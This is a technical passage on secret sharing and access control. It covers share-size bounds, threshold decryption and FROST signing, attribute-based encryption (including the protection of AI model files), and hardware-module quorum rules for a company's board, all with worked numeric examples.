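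That total was the record for three decades. *Secret Sharing at the Shannon Ceiling* (Williamson, 2026), a preprint of 18 August 2026, claims to remove the logarithm. The rule has three classes of holders, equal in size: X, Y and helpers. Each helper pairs the X holders with the Y holders in a different way. A group can use the key if it includes a helper and at least one person from each of that helper's pairs. For nine people, the pairs are as follows.

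| Helper | Pairs |
|---|---|
| h0 | X0 or Y0, X1 or Y1, X2 or Y2 |
| h1 | X1 or Y0, X2 or Y1, X0 or Y2 |
| h2 | X2 or Y0, X0 or Y1, X1 or Y2 |

X0, Y1 and X2 can use the key with h0, for example, but not with h1, because neither X1 nor Y0 is present.

Williamson proves that the shares for n people must total at least n²/9 + 2n/3 times the size of the secret, where n is a multiple of 3 and at least 9. With k people in each class, the proof adds up 4k quantities that cannot be negative. Perfect secrecy makes k + 1 of them at least as large as the secret. The proof then averages the sum over all the ways of relabelling the holders that leave the rule unchanged. Everything cancels except twice the average size of an X or Y share, so that average must be at least (k + 1)/2 times the size of the secret.

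For nine people, k is 3, so the six X and Y holders need at least 12 units between them. The helpers need at least one each, which brings the total to at least 15. Writing the rule as a formula takes 21 names, so Benaloh and Leichter's method can share the key with 21 numbers. The minimum is therefore between 15 and 21. The new result shows that at least one share must be at least twice as large as the secret. This is weaker than the factor of 7/3 from Csirmaz's nine-person rule, but the new result gives the stronger bound for larger groups.

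Williamson credits ChatGPT 5.6 Sol with helping to construct the main argument, and OpenAI's Codex with additional computational exploration. He says he checked the proof line by line and takes full responsibility for it. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent confirmation or refutation. The proof is a few pages long and uses standard inequalities, so other researchers should be able to check it without special software.

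This method cannot produce a limit much higher than Williamson's. Csirmaz showed why by assigning hypothetical totals to groups of each size. With five people, the total is 5 units for any one person, 9 for any two, 12 for any three, 14 for any four and 15 for all five. Each additional person adds one unit less than the one before, and the last still adds 1. These totals satisfy every inequality used in the proofs above, whatever the approval rule, so no proof based only on those inequalities can show that a share must exceed n units or that the total must exceed n². This does not settle whether a real scheme could have such totals.

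Entropy satisfies further inequalities, and Zhen Zhang and Raymond Yeung published the first of them in 1998. But Sebastià Martín, Carles Padró and An Yang later proved that inequalities on any fixed number of variables can give only polynomial lower bounds on share size. Beimel conjectures in his survey that some rules need exponentially large shares, and proving this would take a different approach.

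For thirty people, Williamson's rule needs shares totalling at least 120 units, while Nir's linear scheme can implement any rule with a total of 491,535 units. The total needed for the hardest rule lies between those figures, but nobody knows where.

### What this means for a board

Much more is known about small groups. Khazaei (2026), in *General versus linear secret sharing under statistical security*, finds that linear schemes reach the limits set by the basic entropy inequalities in 140 of the 157 standard cases for five holders, but not in the other 17. Five holders are enough for a non-linear scheme to outperform every linear one under statistical security, but the smallest number of holders for which this is possible under perfect security is unknown.

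The company can easily store the shares from any of these schemes. For a 256-bit key, sharing the key separately for each of Rule R's minimal authorised sets takes 18 numbers, or 576 bytes across the whole board. Nir's scheme takes 19 numbers, or 608 bytes, and the ideal scheme takes 160 bytes.

In a larger organisation, a rule that requires three of ten officers and five of twenty executives has 1,860,480 minimal authorised sets. Sharing the key separately for each set would take about 476 megabytes, compared with 960 bytes for the ideal scheme.

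## Can the holders decrypt or sign without putting the key back together?

In the examples so far, an authorised group recovers the key before using it. Whoever does the final addition then has the whole key and could use it later without anyone's approval. A linear scheme lets the holders avoid this for some kinds of encryption and signature. Each holder applies their share to the ciphertext or message, and the group combines the results using the reconstruction coefficients.

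Under Rule R, S1, E1 and E2 can use their shares and coefficients from the matrix example without anyone calculating the key, 17.

### Decrypting together

The company first replaces its key-encryption key with a key pair. Anyone can encrypt a file key with the public key, but decrypting it requires the private key, which the dealer splits among the holders.

ElGamal encryption, a standard public-key method, works with powers of a fixed number. This example uses powers of 7 modulo 311, which repeat every 31 steps because 7³¹ leaves the remainder 1. Exponents therefore matter only modulo 31, so the shares can serve as exponents. The private key is 17, and the public key is 7¹⁷, which is 47 modulo 311.

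To encrypt the file key 15, the sender picks a random number, say 12, and calculates 7¹² = 195 and 47¹² = 18. The sender then multiplies the file key by 18, which acts as a mask, to get 270. The ciphertext is the pair 195 and 270. Someone with the private key, 17, could recover the mask by calculating 195¹⁷, which is also 18. The three holders can recover it without the private key by each raising 195 to the power of their own share.

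| Holder | Share | Result | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 5 | 195⁵ = 146 | 1 |
| E1 | 16 | 195¹⁶ = 91 | 2 |
| E2 | 20 | 195²⁰ = 234 | −1 |

Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the coefficients become exponents. The group calculates 146 × 91² ÷ 234 = 18 modulo 311, where dividing by 234 means multiplying by 105, because 234 × 105 = 1 modulo 311. The file key is 270 ÷ 18 = 15. Tassa's shares for Rule H work the same way with the coefficients 1, 12 and 18.

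In a real system, the numbers are so large that nobody can feasibly work out a share from its holder's result. Doing so would require solving the discrete logarithm problem. Secrecy is no longer perfect, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could solve this problem and find the private key from the public key alone.

The private key stays protected, but whoever combines the results sees the file key and can keep it, so the holders' approval covers that one file but not each later use of it. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) also describes decryption that leaves the result split among the holders, which helps only if the next step can work with shares too. Holders can also jointly run common symmetric ciphers such as AES, but the calculation is much more complicated because these ciphers lack the simple algebra of ElGamal. Brandão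 and Peralta call them "threshold-unfriendly".

Plain ElGamal also lets an attacker disguise a ciphertext. Doubling the 270 gives 229 modulo 311, and holders who refuse to decrypt the original might agree to decrypt 195 and 229. The result is 30, twice the file key. Practical systems attach a proof to each ciphertext so holders can reject altered copies.

### Signing together

A Schnorr signature uses the same powers of 7. The signer chooses a random secret number, called a nonce, and publishes 7 to that power as a commitment. A hash function turns the commitment, the public key and the message into a number called the challenge. The signer then multiplies the challenge by the private key and adds the nonce to get the response.

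Each part of the response is a sum, so the holders can compute it separately. Suppose S1, E1 and E2 choose the nonces 8, 19 and 3. Their commitments are 105, 126 and 32, whose product is 89 modulo 311. If the hash gives a challenge of 2, their responses are as follows.

| Holder | Calculation | Response modulo 31 |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 8 + 2 × 1 × 5 | 18 |
| E1 | 19 + 2 × 2 × 16 | 21 |
| E2 | 3 + 2 × (−1) × 20 | 25 |

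The responses add up to 64, which is 2 modulo 31, so the signature is the commitment 89 and the response 2. To check it, a recipient raises 7 to the power of the response, which gives 49, and compares this with the commitment times the public key to the power of the challenge. That product is 89 × 47², which is also 49 modulo 311.

The recipient sees an ordinary signature that doesn't show who approved it or under what rule. If the company wants a record of the signatories, it has to keep one separately.

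### Adapting an m-of-n protocol

This simple version is unsafe if the holders sign several messages at once. Suppose E2 is dishonest and waits to see the other commitments in each session before choosing his own. With enough sessions open, he can choose his commitments so that the honest holders' responses combine into a signature on a message that nobody approved.

FROST, a widely used protocol for m-of-n signing, prevents this. *Two-Round Threshold Schnorr Signatures with FROST* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), also known as RFC 9591, specifies the protocol. Each signer commits to two nonces in the first round. In the second, each signer multiplies one of their nonces by a binding factor, which is a hash of the public key, the message, everyone's commitments and the signer's identifier. If E2 changes his commitments, everyone's binding factors change too, which defeats his plan.

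FROST uses Shamir shares, so a company that wants Rule R has to make several changes:

- The dealer produces the shares from the matrix for Rule R instead of a polynomial.
- The coordinator, who runs the session, checks that the signers form an authorised set instead of counting them.
- Each signer uses a reconstruction coefficient in place of Shamir's multiplier. A holder with several shares multiplies each by its own coefficient and adds the results.

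The signers must also agree on which coefficients to use. If S1, S2, E1 and E2 all attend, the group needs only one officer's share of 5, and it can be either officer's. If both officers use the coefficient 1, the group signs with 22 instead of 17 and the signature is invalid. The coordinator can avoid this by inviting only a minimal authorised set. Even if the coordinator makes a mistake, the three executives cannot sign on their own, because no coefficients turn their shares into the key.

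The security proof needs more work. Connolly and colleagues assume that an attacker controls fewer signers than the threshold. Rule R has no equivalent number, because it accepts one group of three (S1, E1 and E2) but rejects another (the three executives). A proof that covers only two dishonest holders would not cover collusion among the three executives, which the rule is meant to prevent.

Such proofs usually show that anyone who could forge signatures could also find the private key from the public key. They do this with an algorithm that simulates the whole system for the forger without knowing the private key. In a 3-of-5 scheme, the algorithm can give two dishonest holders any two numbers as shares, but under Rule R it must give S1 and S2 the same number.

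The vectors used to audit the matrix solve this part of the problem. For the three executives, adding the vector (1, 1, 0) raises the secret without changing their shares. The first step in the proof is to choose a list with the secret 0, such as (0, 19, 4), which gives the executives their usual shares of 16, 20 and 24 and an officer a share of 19. The next step is to add the private key times the vector. The private key is unknown, so the officer's new share cannot be calculated, but 7 to the power of that share can be calculated using the public key, 47, as 7¹⁹ × 47 = 13. This equals 7⁵, the correct value for an officer. The same method works for any linear scheme and any unauthorised set.

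The definition of forgery also has to change. In an m-of-n scheme, a valid signature is a forgery if the honest signers who approved the message and the dishonest signers together number fewer than m. Under Rule R, it is a forgery if those people do not form an authorised set. For example, if E1 is dishonest and only S1 and S2 approve a message, a valid signature on it is a forgery, even though that makes three signers. Researchers are still strengthening the guarantees even for m-of-n rules. *From TS-SUF-2 to TS-SUF-4* (2026) proposes security improvements for FROST2, a variant of FROST.

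Branco and Malavolta (2025), in *Threshold Signatures from One-Way Functions*, construct m-of-n signatures from any one-way function (a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse), and their method extends to monotone rules. Joint signing therefore doesn't depend on the discrete logarithm problem, which a large quantum computer could solve. However, the protocol has to work with the function's internal steps, not just its inputs and outputs, and such constructions are usually too slow for practical use. The result mainly shows what is possible in principle.

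### When holders cheat

The weight-independent signing systems described earlier assume that everyone follows the protocol. FROST does not assume this, but a single signer can still stop a signature by sending a wrong response or none at all. Connolly and colleagues let the coordinator check each response against the signer's public value, which is 7 to the power of their share. E1's public value is 7¹⁶ = 140. Her response in the Schnorr example was 21, and 7²¹ = 265. The coordinator multiplies her commitment by her public value raised to the product of the challenge and her coefficient. This gives 126 × 140⁴, which is also 265. A response of 20 would fail the check because 7²⁰ = 260. If a signer doesn't respond, the company's own software has to detect this.

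Under Rule R, this check cannot distinguish S1 from S2, because both hold the number 5. The coordinator has to rely on their login or a separate signing key to know who responded. Any ideal scheme for Rule R has this limitation, since either officer's share determines the other's. The company could instead split the key separately for each officer. S1 and S2 would then hold unrelated numbers, but each executive would need two numbers, raising the total from five to eight.

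The holders can check the dealer in a similar way. For Rule R the dealer's list is (17, 5, 4), so the dealer publishes 7¹⁷ = 47, 7⁵ = 13 and 7⁴ = 224. E1's row in the matrix is (1, −1, 1), so she calculates 47 × 224 ÷ 13 = 140. This matches 7¹⁶, so her share is correct. This is Feldman's method, extended from polynomials to matrices, and it works for any linear scheme.

Detecting cheats is easier than ensuring that the honest holders can continue without them. To ensure that they can continue, the rule must satisfy a condition called Q2, meaning that no two unauthorised sets together include every holder. Under Q2, if the cheats form an unauthorised set, the remaining holders form an authorised one.

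A plain 3-of-5 rule satisfies Q2, because two unauthorised pairs include at most four people. Rules R and H both fail, because neither the two officers nor the three executives can use the key, but the two groups together include all five holders. A rule fails Q2 whenever some group can block the key without being able to use it, and both boards wanted that kind of veto. The company could satisfy Q2 by letting the two officers together use the key without an executive, but the executives would then lose their veto.

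*On Computational VSS for General Access Structures* (Atapoor, Baghery and colleagues, 2025, preprint) presents a newer framework for checking shares that supports any monotone Q2 rule. Earlier methods for general rules usually depend on discrete logarithms, as Feldman's does. The new framework can use any secure commitment scheme, including one built from hash functions, which should resist quantum computers. Its security proof treats the hash function as perfectly random. Rules R and H fall outside its stated scope, so the company cannot assume that the framework's guarantees apply to them.

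None of these checks prevents a holder from selling a correct share. Farràs and Guiot (2025), in *Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes for General Access Structures*, consider holders who sell a device containing their shares, which recovers the secret when the buyer supplies enough additional shares. An investigator can identify at least one of the sellers by testing the device with different inputs, without opening it. The scheme works for general access structures, however much computing power the sellers have.

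The investigator has to obtain the device and may identify only one of several sellers. The shares must also differ enough to identify their owners, but in the five-number scheme for Rule R, a device containing 5 could have come from either officer. The model assumes that the device outputs the secret, so it doesn't directly cover a holder who secretly rents out a share for joint signing.

### Coinbase's library

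Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, published its cb-mpc library for joint signing in March 2025, as Roberts (2025) reported in *Fortune*. Coinbase says the code comes from the library it uses to protect customers' assets, with significant changes for general use. The documentation includes an example in which any quorum allowed by a given access structure can sign. The structure is a tree of ANDs, ORs and thresholds, so Rule R fits directly. For Rule H, the company should first check whether the library accepts each officer's name twice.

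The example uses ECDSA, a signature scheme common in cryptocurrencies, which is harder to share than Schnorr's. A group can first multiply its shares by the reconstruction coefficients to get numbers that add up to the key. For S1, E1 and E2, these numbers are 5, 1 and 11 modulo 31. The group can then use a protocol designed for any three people who hold numbers that add up to a key.

Signing this way is difficult with ECDSA because it multiplies the private key by a secret random number, as zkSecurity's *Why threshold ECDSA is trickier than it looks* explains. If three holders each have one part of both numbers, the product expands into nine smaller products. Each holder can calculate one of these alone, but the other six combine parts from two different holders. For each of those six, the two holders run an extra protocol that turns the product into a sum and gives each of them one term,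 without revealing either holder's number to the other.

The library can also back up the shares under an access structure, encrypting them so that others can verify the backup without decrypting it. The backup rule needs as much care as the signing rule. If the company signs under Rule R but lets any three of the five restore all the shares, the three executives can use the backup to sign without the officers.

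The security firm Cure53 examined the library before its public release. Heiderich, Kobeissi and Bleichenbacher (2025), in *Audit-Report Coinbase cb-mpc Library Crypto 12.2024*, report that 25 days of analysis found two vulnerabilities and seven lesser issues. Both vulnerabilities were in the function that replaces old shares with new ones for the same key. In the less serious one, the software did not check that everyone was using the same public key and session details.

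The more serious one could leak information about a private share because the software accepted numbers from outside the correct group. The same mistake would affect the ElGamal example. Suppose an attacker replaces 195 with 310, which is −1 modulo 311. S1 then returns 310⁵ = 310 and E1 returns 310¹⁶ = 1, so the attacker learns that S1's share is odd and E1's is even. Other numbers modulo 311 would reveal a share's last digit. The holders can prevent this by raising each number they receive to the power of 31 and rejecting it unless the result is 1.

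Heiderich and colleagues confirmed by 6 January 2025 that Coinbase had fixed all outstanding security issues. Their list of priorities includes secret sharing and the joint protocols, but not access structures as a separate item. A company with Rule R should therefore test the six minimal authorised sets and four largest forbidden groups itself before it trusts the library with a real key.

### What the standards cover

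RFC 9591 covers only m-of-n rules. It represents the consensus of a cryptography research group, but Connolly and colleagues state that it is not a standard. Key generation is outside its main scope, although an appendix describes how a trusted dealer can create Shamir shares.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is more open to other rules. In its January 2026 call for joint cryptographic schemes, Brandão and Peralta write that "threshold" is a term of convenience and that the actual access structure may differ. An appendix explicitly allows submissions for other monotone rules if the designers specify and justify them. However, the call's template profiles describe a system only by its number of participants and the proportion of them an attacker controls, which is not enough to express Rule R.

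Designers must prove that their scheme protects critical properties, such as the secrecy of the key, even if some participants deviate from the protocol. They must also discuss attackers who choose their victims while the protocol is running. A scheme may let a cheating participant stop the calculation if availability is not critical, so failing Q2 does not automatically disqualify Rule R or Rule H.

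The call is meant to collect reference material and is not itself a standard. NIST lists 60 preliminary proposals from three rounds in 2026, including one for FROST and several for AES. It has not yet set deadlines for the full submissions. None of the brief descriptions mentions a rule beyond m-of-n, though the proposals themselves may cover one.

The company can still use Rule R with existing recipients. FROST can produce signatures that ordinary Ed25519 software accepts, and changing the reconstruction coefficients does not change the signature's format. Only the holders and the coordinator need special software.

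## Can the rule be attached to the encrypted file instead?

In joint decryption, the rule is built into the holders' shares, so every file encrypted with the company's public key has the same rule. Ciphertext-policy attribute-based encryption (CP-ABE) puts the rule in the encrypted file instead. Each user's private key carries their attributes, such as "officer" or "executive", and can decrypt any file whose rule those attributes satisfy.

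Bethencourt, Sahai and Waters built the first system of this kind in *Ciphertext-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption* (2007). In their example, an FBI agent encrypts a memo about a bribery case for staff of two public corruption offices, senior managers and one named consultant. She doesn't need to know who all these people are, and the memo stays secret even if someone breaks into the server that stores it.

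However, a CP-ABE rule determines who can decrypt a file alone, so it does not create a quorum. If a file carries the rule "officer AND executive", one person with both attributes can decrypt it, but an officer and an executive with one attribute each cannot, even if they pool their keys.

### From setup to decryption

The scheme uses a pairing, an operation available on certain elliptic curves. As in the ElGamal example, everyone works with powers of a public element, g, and the exponents stay hidden. Multiplying two powers adds their exponents, while pairing them multiplies their exponents. The result of a pairing belongs to a different group and cannot be paired again.

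Suppose the company encrypts a file key under the rule "officer AND executive", with exponents modulo 31.

1. Setup: the attribute authority, which issues keys, chooses two secret numbers, α = 9 and β = 6. These form the master key. It publishes powers based on them, which anyone can use to encrypt.
2. Issuing keys: the authority picks a new random number r for each user. The main part of the key is g to the power (α + r)/β. There is also a part for each attribute, which combines r with a hash of the attribute's name.
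3. Encryption: the sender picks a random number s, here 10, and masks the file key with a power whose exponent is αs = 90, or 28 modulo 31. The sender then splits s according to the rule, into 4 for "officer" and 6 for "executive", and puts powers with these exponents in the ciphertext.
4. Decryption: suppose E1 is an executive and acting officer, and her r is 3. Pairing the main part of her key with the ciphertext gives the exponent s(α + r) = 120, or 27. Her attribute parts give 3 × 4 = 12 and 3 × 6 = 18, which add up to 30. Subtracting this from 27 leaves −3, or 28, so she can remove the mask.

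The hashes cancel only if the attribute in the key matches the one in the ciphertext. E1 therefore cannot use her "officer" part on the piece meant for executives.

Bethencourt and colleagues split s by working down a tree of thresholds, as Benaloh and Leichter did with a secret. In *New Constructions and Proof Methods for Large Universe Attribute-Based Encryption*, Rouselakis and Waters use the matrix of a monotone span program and label its rows by attribute instead of by holder. For this rule, the "officer" row is (0, 1) and the "executive" row is (1, −1). Multiplying them by the list (10, 4) gives the pieces 4 and 6. The user applies the reconstruction coefficients to the results of the pairings, as a group of holders does in joint decryption.

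### Why two people cannot pool their keys

Suppose S1 has only the "officer" attribute, with r = 3, and E2 has only "executive", with r = 4. S1's attribute part gives 3 × 4 = 12 and E2's gives 4 × 6 = 24. Their sum is 36, or 5 modulo 31. The main part of S1's key gives 27, and subtracting 5 leaves 22. The main part of E2's key gives 10 × 13 = 130, or 6 modulo 31, and subtracting 5 leaves 1. Neither result is 28, so the file key stays masked.

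The pieces would fit if the two could turn 4 × 6 into 3 × 6. To do that they would need to know their values of r, which appear in their keys only as exponents.

Bethencourt and colleagues treat this resistance to pooling as the defining property of attribute-based encryption. In *Decentralizing Attribute-Based Encryption*, Lewko and Waters (2011) illustrate why with a university that encrypts a performance review for tenured computer scientists. A tenured chemist must not be able to read it by teaming up with an untenured computer scientist. They also mention systems without this protection, in which a group can decrypt if its members' combined credentials satisfy the rule. Those systems are closer to a quorum, but one person with all the credentials can still act alone.

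The company could write rule R as "officer AND any two of (executive, executive, executive)", but a single "executive" attribute fills all three places, so E1, as acting officer, could decrypt alone. If the attributes are names instead, nobody can satisfy "any two of (E1, E2, E3)", because nobody has two of those names.

### Adding a quorum

The company can still place the authority's master key under Rule R. To issue keys, the authority needs only one secret value, g to the power α/β. It can calculate everything else from public values and fresh random numbers.

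In the example, α/β is 17 modulo 31, because 6 × 17 = 102, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 31. The dealer can share 17 using the matrix for Rule R. S1, E1 and E2 again have the shares 5, 16 and 20, with the coefficients 1, 2 and −1. Each raises g to the power of their share times their coefficient and adds their own randomness to every part of the new key. The recipient multiplies the results to get a working key, without anyone reconstructing the master key. A real protocol would also have to stop recipients from combining partial approvals of different requests. Otherwise, S1's approval of one request and the executives' approval of another could produce a key that no quorum had approved.

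This arrangement lets the quorum decide who gets a key, but not who can open each file. Once a user has a key, she can decrypt every file whose rule she satisfies, including files encrypted later.

If the board wants to approve each file separately, the sender can split the file key into two random parts, then encrypt one with CP-ABE and the other with the joint ElGamal key from the previous section. A user then needs both the right attributes and the cooperation of a quorum. The attribute authority cannot decrypt the file alone, because it lacks the part protected by Rule R.

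### Different rules for different model files

CP-ABE is most useful when an organisation has many files and many readers. An AI developer might have a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights), an adapter (a small set of extra weights that specialises the model) and an evaluation set (questions for testing it).

| File | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | deployment engineer AND security-cleared |
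| Adapter | product team OR (support engineer AND security-cleared) |
| Evaluation set | evaluator AND not on the training team |

A rule that excludes the training team needs a separate attribute, "not on the training team", which the authority issues to everyone else. Bethencourt and colleagues note that doing this for every attribute doubles the number of attributes.

The developer encrypts each file once with a fast cipher such as AES, then encrypts only the short file key with CP-ABE. In the 2007 scheme, each attribute named in the rule adds two exponentiations to encryption, whatever the size of the file. *FABEO*, a later scheme, reduces ciphertext size by 66 per cent and encryption time by at least a third.

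*Revocation-Ready CP-ABE Key Management for Blockchain-Based IoT Data Sharing* (2026) gives timings for a prototype on a laptop. CP-ABE encryption took 42 milliseconds with three attributes joined by AND and 103 milliseconds with six, while decryption took 11 milliseconds in both cases. The prototype handles one-megabyte files of sensor data. For a checkpoint, only the AES step would take much longer.

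*SECNEURON* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses CP-ABE to control access to parts of a language model. It identifies the neurons that matter most for a particular task, such as writing code or answering health questions, and encrypts each group under its own AES key. CP-ABE then protects those keys with rules such as "hospital AND licensed". Everyone downloads the same encrypted model, but users can decrypt only the neurons for their permitted tasks.

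For OPT-6.7B, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, encryption took 136.65 seconds, compared with 136.41 seconds for plain AES. CP-ABE added 8.9 kilobytes to a 6.4-gigabyte file. Changing a user's permissions took six milliseconds and required a 694-byte key, but the user then needed 45 to 167 seconds to decrypt the model again.

The encryption protects the neurons assigned to a task, but the task may also rely on others. Without the keys for code and email, OPT-6.7B's accuracy at predicting the next token of code fell from 72 to 25 per cent. For the larger Gemma-2-27B, accuracy on code fell from 82 to 51 per cent in one test. Wang and colleagues give an example in which Gemma-2 could no longer write meaningful code even though its accuracy was above 35 per cent, but one example is weak evidence that the ability has gone. Their pseudocode also generates 64-bit AES keys, although AES requires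 at least 128 bits and their security estimate assumes 128. This is probably a slip, but it is worth checking before reusing the design.

Pooling is also possible again after decryption, because a customer with the code neurons and another with the health neurons can copy them into one model. Wang and colleagues place this outside their main threat model and suggest running the decrypted model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor. CP-ABE also cannot stop someone who has decrypted a whole checkpoint file from copying it, and it cannot control what a running model does.

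Two other recent systems protect model files without CP-ABE. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a file format that encrypts individual tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up a model, and stores access policies with them. The format depends on a trusted online service to release the keys, and the paper does not address how to protect that service. *LoREnc* (2026) protects adapters as well as the underlying model, and assumes that the user's device keeps the restoration keys in protected hardware. It is meant to make the weights hard to recover in practice, but has no formal cryptographic guarantee.

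### Several authorities

Whoever controls the master key can issue themselves a key with every attribute and decrypt every file. Requiring a quorum to use the master key reduces this risk. Lewko and Waters instead let separate authorities issue different attributes without having to coordinate. For example, the security department could issue "officer" and the company secretary could issue "executive".

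The authorities no longer choose one r for each user, so something else has to prevent pooling. Lewko and Waters give every user a global identifier and hash it to a group element. The sender splits the random number s as before and also splits zero, say into 5 for "officer" and −5 for "executive".

Suppose E1's identifier corresponds to the exponent 3. Her attributes give 4 + 3 × 5 = 19 and 6 − 3 × 5 = −9, which add to s = 10. If she had only the "officer" attribute and teamed up with an executive whose identifier corresponded to 4, the executive's result would be 6 − 4 × 5 = −14. The total would be 5 instead of 10, because the two parts of zero would no longer cancel.

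Under "officer AND executive", neither authority can decrypt alone. But a dishonest security department could issue "officer" to a friendly executive, who could then decrypt the file alone. Under a rule with OR, one dishonest authority may be enough. An auditor can check this by assuming the attacker has all the matrix rows that the dishonest authority controls, plus one user's rows. The file is safe from that combination only if those rows together cannot produce the target.

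The scheme still needs a trusted setup to create the initial public parameters, and its security proof assumes the attacker chooses at the start which authorities to corrupt. Rouselakis and Waters, in *Efficient Statically-Secure Large-Universe Multi-Authority Attribute-Based Encryption*, later proposed a more efficient version that accepts any string as an attribute.

### Taking an attribute away

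When S1 stops being an officer, the authority cannot take back his key. Bethencourt and colleagues suggest putting an expiry date in each key and writing the rule for each new file so that only keys expiring on or after the date of encryption can open it.

CP-ABE can make this comparison one bit at a time. In four bits, August is 1000, September is 1001 and October is 1010. A file encrypted in September requires a key whose expiry month has a 1 in the first position and at least one other 1. A key that expires in October meets both conditions, but a key that expires in August meets only the first. A real system would include the year and probably the day.

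An expired key still decrypts older files. To prevent this, the company can re-encrypt the file keys under a new rule and delete the old ciphertexts. If S1 may have saved a file key or an old ciphertext, the company has to re-encrypt the file itself with a new key. This does not help if he has already copied the decrypted file.

Frequent changes can therefore take a lot of work, as noted in *zk-Guard-R*, a 2026 design for sensor data. It replaces CP-ABE with proofs that a user has the right attributes, without revealing those attributes. *A Conceptual Reference Architecture for Robust, Leakage-Resilient and Verifiable Access Control* instead has the data owner give an intermediary server a special key, which lets the server change the rule in a ciphertext without re-encrypting the file. The architecture is conceptual, and changing the rule does not take back any file keys that users have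 already saved.

### Broken schemes and quantum computers

Schemes that resist pooling are difficult to design, and several published ones have failed. Kudelski Security's *Practical attacks against attribute based encryption* (2021) reports that Venema and Alpár presented attacks on 11 schemes at a conference that year. Kudelski Security implemented three types of attack to show that they work in practice. One broken scheme, YCT14, was available in several open-source libraries. It avoided pairings to suit small devices, but *Attacking Pairing-Free Attribute-Based Encryption Schemes* (Herranz, 2020) warns that schemes cannot be both simple and secure in the usual settings without pairings.

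de la Piedra, Venema and Alpár responded to such failures with automated analysis of new designs. Venema, Alpár and Hoepman are more positive about the field as a whole, finding that pairing-based schemes can provide most of the core properties with strong security at an acceptable cost. A company should therefore choose a scheme with a well-studied proof. Even the 2007 scheme has a proof only in an idealised model, where attackers cannot exploit the particular structure of the group, and Bethencourt and colleagues acknowledged this as a limitation.

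A large quantum computer would break all the pairing-based schemes. This matters now for files with long-term value, because a thief could copy an encrypted checkpoint today and decrypt it once such a computer exists.

The main alternatives are lattice-based schemes, whose security depends on problems such as Learning With Errors. *Ciphertext-Policy ABE for NC^1 Circuits with Constant-Size Ciphertexts from Succinct LWE* (2026) constructs CP-ABE for rules expressed as span-program matrices, with ciphertexts that do not grow with the rule. The scheme relies on a newer and stronger assumption than Learning With Errors, and its security definition requires the attacker to name the target rule before seeing the public parameters. Brakerski and Medina show why standard techniques cannot remove this kind of restriction for some lattice schemes, although nobody knows of an attack that exploits it.

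Registered attribute-based encryption removes the master key. Users generate their own keys and register the public parts. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) describes a lattice version, but the rule is attached to the user's key instead of the file. The construction also needs indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs that is still far too slow for ordinary use.

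A company that wants to use CP-ABE now can protect its files against quantum computers by splitting each file key, as above, but sharing the quorum's part directly under Rule R instead of encrypting it with ElGamal. A quantum computer could then recover the CP-ABE part from a stolen ciphertext but not the quorum's part, because the shares are perfectly secret. The company would also have to deliver and store the shares without relying on encryption that a quantum computer could break.

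## Should people hold shares, or should a hardware module count their approvals?

The company can also apply Rule R (at least one officer and at least two executives) without splitting the key. It keeps the whole key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them, and configures the device to act only after enough people approve. This is usually called HSM quorum authentication.

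As Securosys' *Smart Key Attributes* explains, the industry traditionally designed HSMs to stop anyone from extracting a key, and left other software to decide who could use it. An intruder with access to the device could therefore sign or decrypt data without seeing the key. Securosys, which makes HSMs, now lets customers attach approval rules to individual keys, which the device itself enforces.

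### Two ways to open one file

Suppose S1, E1 and E2 want to decrypt one file key. With shares, they do it as follows:

1. A dealer has already given them the shares 5, 16 and 20 and destroyed the key.
2. They send their shares to one machine.
3. The machine applies the reconstruction coefficients and gets the key, 17.
4. It decrypts the file key and then erases the 17.

With HSM quorum authentication, they do it as follows:

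1. The device has generated the key itself. It stores the key, the rule and a public key for each approver.
2. An application sends the device the encrypted file key and asks for decryption.
3. S1, E1 and E2 each check the request and sign it with their own approval key.
4. The device verifies the signatures, checks that the signers satisfy Rule R and decrypts the file key.

Approval signatures contain no part of the key. The three executives cannot use the key because the firmware rejects their request, whereas with shares they would lack data they need.

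Firmware can also enforce rules that shares cannot, such as a veto by one person. In one example from Securosys' *Authorization Policy*, a fraud detection engine can block a key, and two of five fraud analysts can unblock it.

### What the vendors' quorums cover

Vendors use the word "quorum" for several different things.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out HSMs through its CloudHSM service. AWS's *The quorum category in CloudHSM CLI* lists the operations that can require a quorum: signing with a key, sharing it with other users, changing its attributes, and wrapping or unwrapping other keys with it (encrypting them for export or decrypting them on import). The list does not include ordinary decryption, so a company that wants a quorum over its key-encryption key would have to store its file keys as wrapped keys and disable ordinary decryption with that key. Otherwise, one user might be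 able to decrypt a file key as if it were any other data. According to AWS's *Generate a symmetric AES key with CloudHSM CLI*, each key has one quorum number for use and another for management, which is enough for "any three users" but not for Rule R.

Thales and Entrust use a form of secret sharing within their HSM systems. In Thales' *Multifactor Quorum Authentication*, the Luna HSM splits a role's login secret among up to 16 USB devices called PED keys. When enough holders present their PED keys, the HSM combines the pieces internally and logs the role in. The holders approve this login, after which the role can do everything its permissions allow.

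Entrust's *nShield Security World v13.9.6 Management Guide* (2026) describes operator card sets, which are sets of smart cards used with nShield HSMs. Each card stores a fragment of the keys that protect an application's keys, and the HSM needs enough cards to rebuild those protecting keys. A card can belong to only one set, so the company cannot express Rule R with a single set. It could split each file key into two random parts and encrypt them under two different application keys. One officer's card would unlock the first application key, and two executives' cards would unlock the second.

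Securosys supports Rule R directly. A policy consists of groups of approvers, each with its own quorum. The company can require one of two officers AND two of three executives. It can write Rule H (any three people, at least one of them an officer) as two alternatives joined by OR: one officer and two executives, or two officers and one executive.

| Product | What the quorum covers | Rule R for one key? | Who can change the rule |
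|---|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudHSM | Signing and key management, but not ordinary decryption | No | The company sets a key's quorum when it creates, imports or unwraps the key |
| Thales Luna | Login to a role | No | A user authorised to change the role's secret |
| Entrust nShield | Loading a key into the HSM | Only by combining two card sets | Administrators can move keys to a new card set, unless the company disabled this at setup |
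| Securosys | Using, blocking or unblocking a key, or changing its policy | Yes | Anyone who satisfies the key's "modify" rule |

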